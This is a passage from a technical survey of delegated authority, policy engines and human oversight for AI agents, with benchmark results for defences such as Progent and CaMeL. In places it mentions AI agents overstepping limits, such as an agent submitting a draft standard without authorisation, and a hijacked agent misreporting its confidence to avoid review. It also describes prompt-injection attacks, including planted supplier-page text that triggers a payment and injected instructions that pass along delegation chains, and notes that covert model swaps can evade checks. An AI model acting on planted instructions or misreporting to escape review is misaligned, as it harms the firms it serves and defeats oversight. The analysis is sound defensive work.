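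A divided budget may leave one sub-agent with money it doesn't need while another runs out. The firm could instead let all its sub-agents draw on one account, but then a single system has to reserve the money for each order before a sub-agent places it. Otherwise, two sub-agents could both see that $5,000 remains and each place a $4,000 order.

The graph does not solve this problem, because it tracks access to resources, not spending. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a grant from Alice that lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates. Before a trade, a smart contract would check that Alice owns the agent, that the grant exists, that she has not revoked it and that the date is within the period. None of these checks adds up earlier trades, so if Alice meant $50,000 in total, the agent could exceed her limit with its second trade.

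Separate permissions can combine to give an agent more authority than anyone intended. Suppose one manager lets the agent edit the list of approved suppliers and another lets it pay any supplier on the list. The agent can then pay anyone by adding them to the list. Bucci calls for a check on an agent's combined authority at the moment it acts. A ban on combining permissions would be too strict, because delegates often have good reason to use their own permissions alongside those they have received.

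### Central providers and decentralised identifiers

In the five-step grant, the supplier relies on an identity provider to confirm who the manager and the agent are. South and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks. The user may have to authorise the agent separately at each service, much like setting up a new email program. A provider that confirms every interaction can follow an agent's activity from one service to another.

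A decentralised identifier, or DID, does not depend on such a provider. The agent's software generates a private key and a matching public key, and derives the identifier from the public key. To prove that it controls the identifier, the agent uses the private key to sign a message chosen by the supplier, and the supplier checks the signature with the public key. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of an identifier. The firm could sign one that lets the agent spend up to $5,000 per order, and the agent could show the supplier only the parts relevant to its purchase.

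Ramil and colleagues argue that central registration does not suit agents, because agents can be copied and retired at machine speed and work across platforms with no common registrar. The argument is good for agents that trade with strangers but weaker for agents inside a firm, where the login system already acts as a registrar. Cloud operators also issue identities to software through a standard called SPIFFE, which Ramil and colleagues consider compatible with their own system.

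With decentralised identifiers, a supplier can verify that a certain key signed a credential, but it still has to find out whether that key belongs to the firm. South and colleagues note that OpenID Connect has well-tested ways to renew and revoke tokens, which systems based on verifiable credentials would need to reproduce at scale. They consider it most practical to combine the two, for example by putting a verifiable credential inside an ordinary agent token.

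A key also does not prove which model is using it. Ramil and colleagues propose recording a fingerprint of the agent's model and then comparing the agent's behaviour, such as response times and how often it refuses requests, with the declared values. According to their analysis, someone could still secretly replace the model if the new one stayed within the permitted range on every measure.

### The confused deputy

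An agent with a genuine credential can still make the wrong request. In the confused deputy problem, which Tomašev and colleagues trace to Hardy (1988), someone without authority tricks a trusted program into misusing the authority it holds. Prompt injection is one way to do this. For example, instructions on an approved supplier's product page could lead the agent to pay a $4,500 deposit that the firm does not owe. The payment would pass every check, because the agent, the supplier and the amount would all be within the grant.

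Narrow grants of authority reduce the damage a planted instruction can do. In an example from Ibrahim and Li, a design document contains such an instruction, telling the agent to release the company's code. The agent that reads the document can't comply because it has no access to the code, but it reports to a planning agent that can delegate that access to a coding agent. If the report includes the instruction and the planning agent follows it, the coding agent will have a valid chain of authority back to Alice.

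An agent that serves several people can also use one person's authority while working for another. Suppose Alice may read salary files and Bob may not, and both delegate to the same assistant. The conditions in Ibrahim and Li's proof do not require the delegation chain and the session to belong to the same person. The assistant could therefore use Alice's delegation to open a salary file while working for Bob, if Bob's session covers the salary folder. The firm could prevent this by giving the assistant a separate identity for each person it serves.

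### Valid when issued but not when used

The draft threat model from the Decentralized Identity Foundation groups the failures of delegated authority into five categories. A grant of authority may be too broad, or it may leave no record that connects an action to the permission behind it. A system may check the grant at login but not when the agent acts. An impostor may obtain the agent's keys, or the agent may follow its instructions exactly and still do something its principal never wanted. Bucci argues that all five get worse over time. The draft does not estimate how common each failure is.

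In one example, an AI agent and a person wrote a proposed internet standard on delegated authority and submitted it through an open channel without the working group's authorisation. The records showed a valid contributor, but no control checked whether the group had wanted the submission.

A credential can also remain valid after its task is finished. If the firm authorises an agent to equip a new workshop by the end of the month, and the work is finished on the 12th, the agent can keep buying machinery for more than two weeks. Bucci calls this ghost execution and wants standards to record the end of a task separately from the expiry of a credential. Automatic renewal would make the problem worse, because it extends the credential without checking whether the task is finished.

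The principal may also lose the ability to revoke a grant, however quickly the system would have acted on a revocation. An older woman might authorise an agent to pay her bills and manage her savings, and then have a stroke. Her credential remains valid, so the agent continues under instructions that she can no longer change. Bucci proposes that systems track what the draft calls subject agency state, meaning the principal's present ability to direct the agent, and distinguishes five states:

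- **Normal:** the agent follows her current instructions.
- **Temporarily unavailable:** it continues under her earlier ones.
- **Impaired:** it does only what she approved in advance for this situation, and holds any new instructions.
- **Unresponsive:** a person she named beforehand takes over.
- **Permanently incapacitated:** a legally designated person has authority, guided by her earlier wishes.

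These states are hard to tell apart from a distance. Bucci would infer them from signs such as whether the person responds and whether her behaviour has changed. But a hiker without a phone signal and a patient in a coma both fail to answer messages, and wrongly finding a healthy person impaired would take away her control of her money. The draft leaves open who should decide. If the agent's authority expired after a short time unless she renewed it herself, no one would need to make a diagnosis, but her bills would go unpaid if it expired while she was in hospital.

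When a manager leaves a firm, a supplier that checks only the signature and expiry date on her agent's credential will continue to accept it. In Ibrahim and Li's graph, the agent loses access when the firm removes the manager's own permissions, unless another authorised person has also delegated to it.

### What current protocols carry

Several protocols carry some information about delegation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different vendors find and message one another. OAuth Token Exchange passes authority between services, and a draft protocol called AAuth adds a description of the agent's task. UCAN and ZCAP are formats for permissions that a holder can narrow and pass on. The table combines Bucci's comparison with what Ibrahim and Li report about MCP.

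| Protocol | What it carries | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | OAuth 2.1 tokens, with the same kind of delegation and scope as OAuth 2.0 | The principal's current ability to direct the agent |
| A2A | Messages between agents | The principal's current ability to direct the agent |
| OAuth Token Exchange | A record of who acts for whom | Protection of that record from tampering, and a test of whether the authority should continue |
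| AAuth (draft) | A "mission" that describes the task | Attenuation along a chain |
| UCAN and ZCAP | A signed chain in which each grant can only become narrower | The end of the task, and the principal's current ability to direct the agent |

The evidence that organisations use the underlying standards is stronger than the evidence that they use them for agents. OAuth is in everyday use, and Ramil and colleagues name Microsoft Entra Verified ID and the European Blockchain Services Infrastructure as large systems that use decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials. These examples do not show that suppliers accept such credentials from AI agents. Bucci describes UCAN and ZCAP as leading candidates in the Foundation's continuing work but gives no adoption figures.

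The payment arrangements are also proposals. South and colleagues would leave the user's card with a booking service that enforces a spending limit, while Ramil and colleagues would put the limit in a smart contract. A firm whose suppliers do not check delegation credentials has to enforce its limits itself, through the agent's payment card or the software that sends its orders.

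## Rules checked before each action

A firm can enforce its own limits by placing a policy engine between its purchasing agent and the software that sends orders. The engine blocks any order that breaks a rule before it reaches a supplier.

### Instructions, credentials and enforced rules

If the firm writes "never spend more than $5,000 on one order" in the agent's prompt, the agent will usually comply, but it may misread the instruction or follow planted text that contradicts it. Joshi and colleagues discuss A2AS, a security framework that relies mainly on the model to interpret such rules. Its designers acknowledge that variations in the model's reasoning can lead to partial compliance. If a hijacked agent proposes a $30,000 order, a policy engine blocks it regardless of the agent's reasoning.

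A credential shows that the agent has permission to act, but a permitted action can still be wrong in the circumstances. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with authority to issue refunds up to a set amount. A refund within that limit may still need a manager's review, or may fall in a period when the firm has suspended refunds. Software can easily compare today's date with a list of suspended periods, so their claim that ordinary authorisation systems cannot express such conditions goes too far. But somebody has to write the conditions down, and the software needs reliable information about the circumstances.

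### From proposal to verdict

Suppose the agent wants to buy $3,000 of drill bits, and the firm requires a manager's approval above $2,000.

1. The agent calls a purchasing tool, giving the supplier, the items and the price in separate fields.
2. The engine intercepts the call before the tool runs. It reads the price and supplier from the fields, and looks up the approved list and the week's spending in the firm's own records.
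3. It applies the rules. The supplier is on the list, the price is below $5,000 and the week's total stays below $20,000, but the price is above $2,000.
4. It escalates the order to the manager. It would have allowed a $1,500 order and blocked a $6,000 one.
5. It records the proposal, the verdict, the rule that decided the matter and the version of the rules in force.

AgenticRei, a prototype built by Joshi and colleagues, refuses an action if the engine times out, fails or finds no rule that permits it. Its record includes a fingerprint of the rule set, so an investigator can tell which rules applied. But the record stores the names of an order's attributes without their values, so the investigator could not rerun the decision from the record alone.

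An engine can stop only the actions that pass through it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) guarantees that no forbidden action takes place, but only if the engine checks every action and observes events accurately. If the purchasing agent also has a web browser, it could order from a supplier's website without calling the purchasing tool. Programs that the agent writes cause a similar problem, because a request to run a script does not show everything the script will do. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore enforces rules in the operating system, where it can catch the script's actions as they happen.

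### AgentSpec, Progent and CaMeL

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or make the model re-examine its plan.

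Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on 750 risky coding instructions, 250 dangerous household tasks for a robot and eight traffic scenarios. The rules prevented all the household hazards and traffic violations. In the coding tests, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333. The rules flagged about 91% if we exclude two categories in which the agent's code lacked the requested flaw. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary. The robot completed 54.3% of safe tasks with the rules and 58.6% without them. Each check took one to three milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for the categories of risk they tested, so these results show how well rules handle dangers their writers foresaw.

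*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task, because writing them by hand would take too long. In one example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The initial rules permit only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the model proposes allowing the agent to read emails and post to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The rules don't permit sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt and tells the agent to continue with its task.

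The attacker could instead try to trick the model into adding that permission. If P is the current set of rules, P′ the proposed one, and A(P) the set of tool calls that P allows, Progent applies the change automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks this condition. Any change that would allow something new needs approval. This applies the rule of attenuation to one agent over time. In the tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

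Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These tests approved every new permission automatically, so they measure how well the model writes rules but not how much protection the approval step adds. When security-conscious people reviewed the permissions on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

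Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that persuaded the agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel, because every action involved would be permitted. Text on one approved supplier's page could similarly persuade a purchasing agent to pay $4,000 for parts that another approved supplier sells for $3,000.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, also in 2025, to keep untrusted text from changing an agent's plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL expresses the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the labels whenever the program calls a tool. A supplier's page could then provide a price but could not add a payment to the plan. If the page also provided a bank account number, a rule could block payments to account numbers from that source. However, the agent can't easily change its plan when it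 learns something useful, such as that the supplier is out of stock.

### How the designs compare

*SecureClaw* (2026) and *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which each present a rival system, compared Progent with CaMeL. The table shows their results alongside those of the original developers.

| Design | Tested by | Harmful actions or attacks | Legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Wang and colleagues | Flagged 91% of risky programs; stopped all household and traffic violations | Robot completed 54.3%, down from 58.6% |
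| Progent | Shi and colleagues, on AgentDojo | 1.0% of attacks succeeded | Little change |
| Progent | *SecureClaw*, on AgentDojo | 3.8% of attacks succeeded | 60.8% completed |
| Progent | *Agent-Sentry*, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 11.6% of attacks succeeded | 93.7% completed |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw*, on AgentDojo | No attacks succeeded | 29.9% completed |
| CaMeL | *Agent-Sentry*, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 0.7% of attacks succeeded | 31.0% completed |

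CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed less than a third of its legitimate tasks. An unprotected agent would also fail some of these tasks, so CaMeL accounts for only part of the shortfall. In Agent-Sentry's tests, CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 for Progent. The two measurements of Progent's usefulness differ by 33 points, which suggests that the loss of usefulness depends heavily on the tasks and on how a team adapts Progent to them.

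AgentDojo also favours designs that make a plan and keep to it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. They built 60 harder tasks that all require this, and put helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying, in the material the agent reads. CaMeL and Progent both lost much of their usefulness on these tasks, CaMeL because it depends on the initial plan and Progent because accurate rules are harder to write when an agent has many tools.

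The newest comparison, *INFUSE* (October 2026), is less favourable still. It tested versions of both designs adapted for command-line agents. In nine of ten comparisons, the attackers' success rate was not clearly different from the rate without a defence. Progent also reduced completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of four models. These results apply only to the adapted versions, but success on AgentDojo may not carry over to a firm's own agents.

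### Duties, exceptions and conflicting rules

AgentSpec and Progent mainly decide whether an action may go ahead. A firm may also want an action to create a duty, such as telling the safety officer after buying a solvent. Joshi and colleagues express such requirements as deontic policies, which state what an agent may do, must not do and must do. Their main example is a bank's payment agent, which has four kinds of rule:

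- A **prohibition** stops the agent from making a high-value payment on its own.
- A **permission** lets it make the payment if it presents an approval signed by the treasury authority named in the policy.
- An **obligation** requires it to report the payment to the US financial-crime regulator within 15 days.
- A **dispensation** waives the report if the customer is legally exempt.

When the treasury approves a high-value payment, both the prohibition and the permission apply. A separate priority rule puts the permission above the prohibition, so the payment goes ahead. Another priority rule puts the dispensation above the obligation. In Cedar, a widely used policy language, a prohibition always overrides a permission. Joshi and colleagues say that such engines cannot express these exceptions, but a prohibition that applies "unless the treasury has approved" would allow the same payment.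 Named priorities are still useful when different departments write the rules, because they record which rule prevailed and the firm can control who may change the order.

The engine can also apply rules to categories. If the firm prohibits purchases of hazardous chemicals, the rule covers a new solvent as soon as someone classifies it as hazardous, without the solvent being added to the rule by name. The engine would still allow the purchase of a hazardous solvent that nobody had classified.

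Obligations are weaker than prohibitions. AgenticRei registers the duty to file a report, passes it to the agent and alerts someone if the agent misses the deadline, but it can't make the agent file. By the deadline, the payment has already gone out. If the report is essential, the firm should require it before the payment.

Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements. Joshi and colleagues did not test how many harmful actions the prototype stops, and the prototype only simulates checking the signatures on credentials. Mistakes in their payment example show how hard such rules are to write. The policy blocks everything it does not explicitly permit, and its only permission requires treasury approval, so the agent could not make even a small payment without that approval. The reporting duty applies to every approved payment, although the accompanying text says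 it covers only those above a legal threshold. They acknowledge that writing policies currently takes expertise in both governance and formal logic, and that their system lacks a tool to check policies for conflicts in advance.

### AgentBound and its three sources of rules

Kaul and colleagues propose AgentBound, a system that takes its rules from three sources. The delegation sets out what the agent has authority to do. The owner's signed "constitution" sets out how the agent should behave, including when it must ask for approval. The site's "action contract" describes what an action does on that site, including who will see the result and whether anyone can reverse it.

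Each source gives a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. In one example, an advertising agent's delegation permits it to launch a campaign, but the constitution requires a review, so a person must approve the campaign first. That approval satisfies the constitution but does not extend the agent's authority, so it could not override a denial from the delegation.

This is safer than letting one rule override another, but it makes unnecessary delays more likely. If each of the three sources wrongly held up 2% of legitimate orders, and their mistakes were independent, together they would hold up about 5.9% (1 − 0.98³). The site's contract also creates a conflict of interest, because a supplier that wants a sale could describe a non-refundable deposit as refundable. A constitution that requires review only for irreversible purchases would then allow the purchase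 without review.

For each decision, AgentBound issues a receipt containing the action, the verdicts and the exact versions of the delegation, constitution and contract. The agent signs the receipt first, then AgentBound signs both the receipt and the agent's signature, so a later change to either would be detectable. An auditor can retrieve the same versions and rerun the decision.

A rerun can show that AgentBound applied the rules correctly to the recorded facts, but not that those facts were true. For example, the constitution might require a review when the agent's confidence is low. If the agent reports its own confidence, a hijacked agent could give a high figure, and the receipt would still pass the audit.

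AgentBound also covers agents that run on a schedule. For each run, the system uses a long-lived delegation to issue a short-lived credential tied to the latest constitution. The delegation cannot authorise actions directly. If the firm changes a rule on Tuesday afternoon, the agent's Tuesday night run follows the updated rule without a new delegation.

Kaul and colleagues specify a benchmark for AgentBound but report no results, so there is no evidence yet of how many harmful actions it stops, how many legitimate ones it blocks or how much delay it adds.

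### Running totals and sequences of actions

Suppose the purchasing agent proposes five orders of $4,900 in one week, none of which requires the firm's approval. Each order passes the $5,000 rule, so an engine that checks each order separately allows all five, and the firm spends $24,500 despite its $20,000 weekly limit.

To enforce both limits, the engine has to store T, the amount already spent that week, and allow an order of price x only if

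x ≤ $5,000 and T + x ≤ $20,000.

After four orders, T is $19,600. The fifth would raise it to $24,500, so the engine blocks it. The agent can still spend $400.

The firm also has to decide what counts as a week. If T resets at midnight on Sunday, the agent can place four orders just before midnight and four just after, spending $39,200 in a few minutes. Defining T as the total over the previous seven days prevents this. The engine must also count orders from every sub-agent that shares the budget.

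In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) simulated 500 financial requests, each acceptable on its own. An engine without memory approved all 500. One that used the agent's history let only two through without review and began refusing requests after 11. But an early version of this engine also refused legitimate requests, because frequent harmless actions in one context raised the agent's risk score in another. Fernandez fixed this by keeping a separate count for each agent, type of action and resource. Each agent therefore gets its own two approvals, so a hundred agents could take two hundred actions in total. This works for limiting repetition, but enforcing a budget requires a single total.

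The order of actions can matter as well as their number. *Sapien* (2026) describes rules for whole sequences of tool calls. Its engine allows a new action only if the sequence so far, including that action, could be the beginning of a permitted one. It can also carry values from one step to the next, so the firm could require the agent to obtain a quote before each order and could block any order whose price differs from the quote.

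### Cases that rules handle badly

People can only write rules for situations they have thought of. A list of forbidden actions allows everything else, so AgenticRei and Progent block whatever their rules do not permit. This protects the firm from unforeseen harmful actions but also blocks unforeseen useful ones. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has to identify tasks that become impossible because a strict policy forbids a step they require. An engine can escalate unfamiliar actions instead of blocking them, but this creates more work for the manager.

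Some terms in rules need judgement. If the firm permits orders only for an "approved purpose", the agent can write "workshop maintenance" beside any order, and the engine can check that this phrase is on a list but not that it is true. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examined 22 runs in which its checks raised false alarms. In 15, the user had authorised a recipient in ordinary prose, but the system's list of permitted recipients did not reflect this. In the other seven, the policy was ambiguous. For example, one agent posted to a page of a website when it was unclear whether its permission covered the whole site.

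The firm can replace some judgements with facts from its own records. For example, it could require each order to carry the number of an open repair job, which the engine can look up. Sapien sends conditions written in ordinary language to a model, along with a narrowly defined question, but the verdict then depends on the model's judgement and is no longer certain to follow the rule.

Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. The purchasing agent may need to read a confidential drawing, and it may write notes to suppliers, but a note that describes the drawing to the wrong supplier reveals the firm's design. A sequence rule could stop the agent from writing to outsiders after it reads a drawing, but it would also block legitimate orders for custom parts, because those suppliers need the drawing. Broader monitoring can cause many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026)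 cites earlier work in which formal monitors caught most attacks in recorded runs but also raised alarms in 29.3% of harmless runs.

More elaborate rules checked before an action can also lead to more wrong interventions. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), an engine with a rich set of rules stopped 798 of 842 unsafe events, or 94.8%. It intervened wrongly 4.2% of the time, twice as often as a simpler system based on roles and a list of permitted actions.

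Finally, someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Language models can help, but they make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules from examples and descriptions of the risks. The rules caught 87% of risky programs and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. For household tasks, their paper reports 71% recall, which would mean the rules missed 29% of dangerous tasks, but it also says they stopped 96%. One rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. Another did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe.

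A person can correct such errors before the rules take effect, but may not notice them just by reading the rules. Before enforcing new rules, the firm could test them on several months of past orders. The test would show whether a rule blocks routine purchases, but not whether it misses a kind of fraud the firm has never experienced.

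## Human approval and interruption

When a policy engine escalates a $3,000 order, the result depends on the manager who receives it. People oversee agents in three main ways. With approval before each action, the agent waits for a person to allow or refuse what it proposes. With supervision, the agent works without waiting while a person watches and can interrupt. With review afterwards, a person checks the finished work and corrects or reverses what they can. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which draws on interviews with developers, also counts the limits people set beforehand and the plans they make with an agent as forms of oversight.

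### What each method requires of a person

All three methods fail if the person lacks information, time, competence or the freedom to refuse.

| Requirement | Approval before each action | Supervision with power to interrupt | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | What this action will do, and to whom | What the agent is doing now and what it will do next | The result, and the steps and assumptions behind it |
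| Time | A decision on every action, while the agent waits | Continuous attention, and enough warning to step in | A check before the effects become permanent |
| Competence | Judging the consequences of one action | Seeing that a series of actions is going wrong | Finding an error in work that looks complete |
| Freedom to refuse | Saying no without blame for the delay | Stopping work that is half finished | Rejecting work that others may already rely on |

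Approval prompts often leave out the information a person needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that users' approval played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some involved both. The manager of a purchasing agent needs to see the supplier, the items, the price and whether the firm can cancel, because she cannot judge a purchase from the name of a software function.

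An approver's freedom to refuse depends on the firm. A legal commentary published by Mondaq observes that organisations tend to see people who withhold approval as the cause of friction. If a manager can't refuse a purchase without getting into trouble, their approval may matter for legal responsibility, but it doesn't prevent a bad purchase.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes approving a coding agent's actions from checking its results. The same distinction applies to the purchasing agent, which might buy the right part after sending a confidential drawing to three suppliers who didn't need it. A manager who checked only the delivery would not discover that the drawing had been shared.

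### Anthropic's data on how people oversee agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how people oversee agents in ordinary use. It draws on data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from other companies' software that uses Claude models. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could see the sampled calls only one at a time.

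| Measure | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | Manual approval was the default, so some new users may not have changed it yet |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users | Experienced users may attempt harder tasks |
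| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones | Both figures are upper bounds |
| Tool calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% | Some calls may have been simulations |

A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic also estimates that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and that 73% had a person involved in some way.

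Claude classified the tool calls by complexity, human involvement and reversibility, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. In the checks that staff could make, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The true rates of human involvement could therefore be well below 87% and 67%. Long tasks also carry more weight in the sample because they make many calls, and almost half of the sample is software engineering. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Irreversible actions make up only 0.8% of the sample, but that is still about 8,000 calls.

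Later data also shows people leaving most of the detail to agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each prompt led to around ten actions. In a survey of software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, while 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44.3% of 230 agent-written code changes entered established projects without a human reviewer. The sample is small, and the figure excludes reviews by the change's own author, so it could miss developers who read their own agent's code.

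### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. The company takes these rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

It is reasonable to suspect that users approve permission prompts without checking them carefully, since they may see dozens a day, most of them harmless, and each one holds up their work. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they are willing to say no. Many also avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission checks switched off.

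But an approval rate can't prove fatigue, because it depends on how many requests deserve refusal. If 10 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfectly attentive person will approve 990 of them, or 99%. Someone who approves 93% will refuse at least 60 safe requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that approved 713 of 720 requests in an illustrative snapshot, a high rate that fatigue can't explain. The comparison with plans doesn't prove fatigue either, since a user may reject a harmless plan in favour of an approach that looks better.

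A better test is to show people requests that are known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

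The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support its product decision to make an AI reviewer the default in place of most prompts.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar decline among people doing real work. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Improvements in the agents don't easily explain this, because the shift followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The code changes under review stayed the same size, but size is a crude measure of difficulty, so some reviewers may have learned which work needed less attention.

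### How many errors people catch

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of looking for independent evidence. Researchers studied this bias, and human supervision of machines more generally, long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but deprives them of the practice they need to step in when the system fails. Later studies found that people monitor a system less closely when it is reliable, and that those who are "out of the loop" understand less of what it is doing.

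In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with a coding agent. They gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short programming tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning the code broke a requirement but passed the checks supplied with the task. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%.

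Most of the others had tried to check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have revealed the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill mattered more, since beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

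Participants also did better just after the agent had visibly failed, fixing 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence about how quickly vigilance fades. The overall rate also depends heavily on the defects chosen, as participants fixed 75% in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

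Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, compared with 53.9% for those who saw only the actions a model had escalated.

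A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. The group with its own rules faced 11 prompts on average instead of 18, so fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. The study also counts any unrequested action as overreach, even if it is harmless, so a person who approves $12 of travel insurance may be accepting something they want.

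Reviewing an agent's work afterwards has similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, people and the agent tried to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, but 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

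These results raise the loss at which a review is worth its cost. For the purchasing agent, that break-even loss was about $571 if the manager caught 70% of its errors. It rises to about $2,940 if she catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did.

### How much one person can oversee

Suppose the firm now runs 30 agents and each sends the manager 40 requests a day. If she spends 30 seconds on each, the 1,200 requests take

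1,200 × 30 seconds = 36,000 seconds = 10 hours.

A reviewer working eight hours without a break can deal with 960 requests. If she can spare two hours from her other work, she can deal with 240, or one request in five.

Yan's participants who reviewed every action spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or 8 seconds each, and let through 40% of the actions nobody had asked for. At that speed, a reviewer could get through 1,200 requests in about 2.6 hours. Difficult checks take much longer. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

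The same arithmetic gives a limit on the manager's span of control. If she has T seconds a day, each agent sends r requests, and each request takes t seconds, she can oversee at most

T ÷ (r × t)

agents. With two hours a day, 40 requests per agent and 30 seconds per request, the limit is six. The formula assumes that requests can wait for her, so it is too generous if they arrive together or an agent is losing money while it waits.

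Some people already run about that many agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that 28.6% of its employees managed five or more agents at once in a week. A user at the 99th percentile ran agents for a total of about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running nonstop. Sub-agents add to the load. Cursor's *Insights Lab* reports that 81% of the coding tool's heaviest users had agents that used sub-agents in June 2026, compared with 15% of typical users. These figures don't show how many agents people can oversee with an acceptably low error rate.

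### Whether interruption is better than approval

Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires people to be in a position to intervene when it matters, not to approve every action. It advises against rules requiring such approval because they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Interruption is the better method only if approval catches few errors, and if people who stop approving actions keep watching, notice trouble in time, and can undo whatever has already happened.

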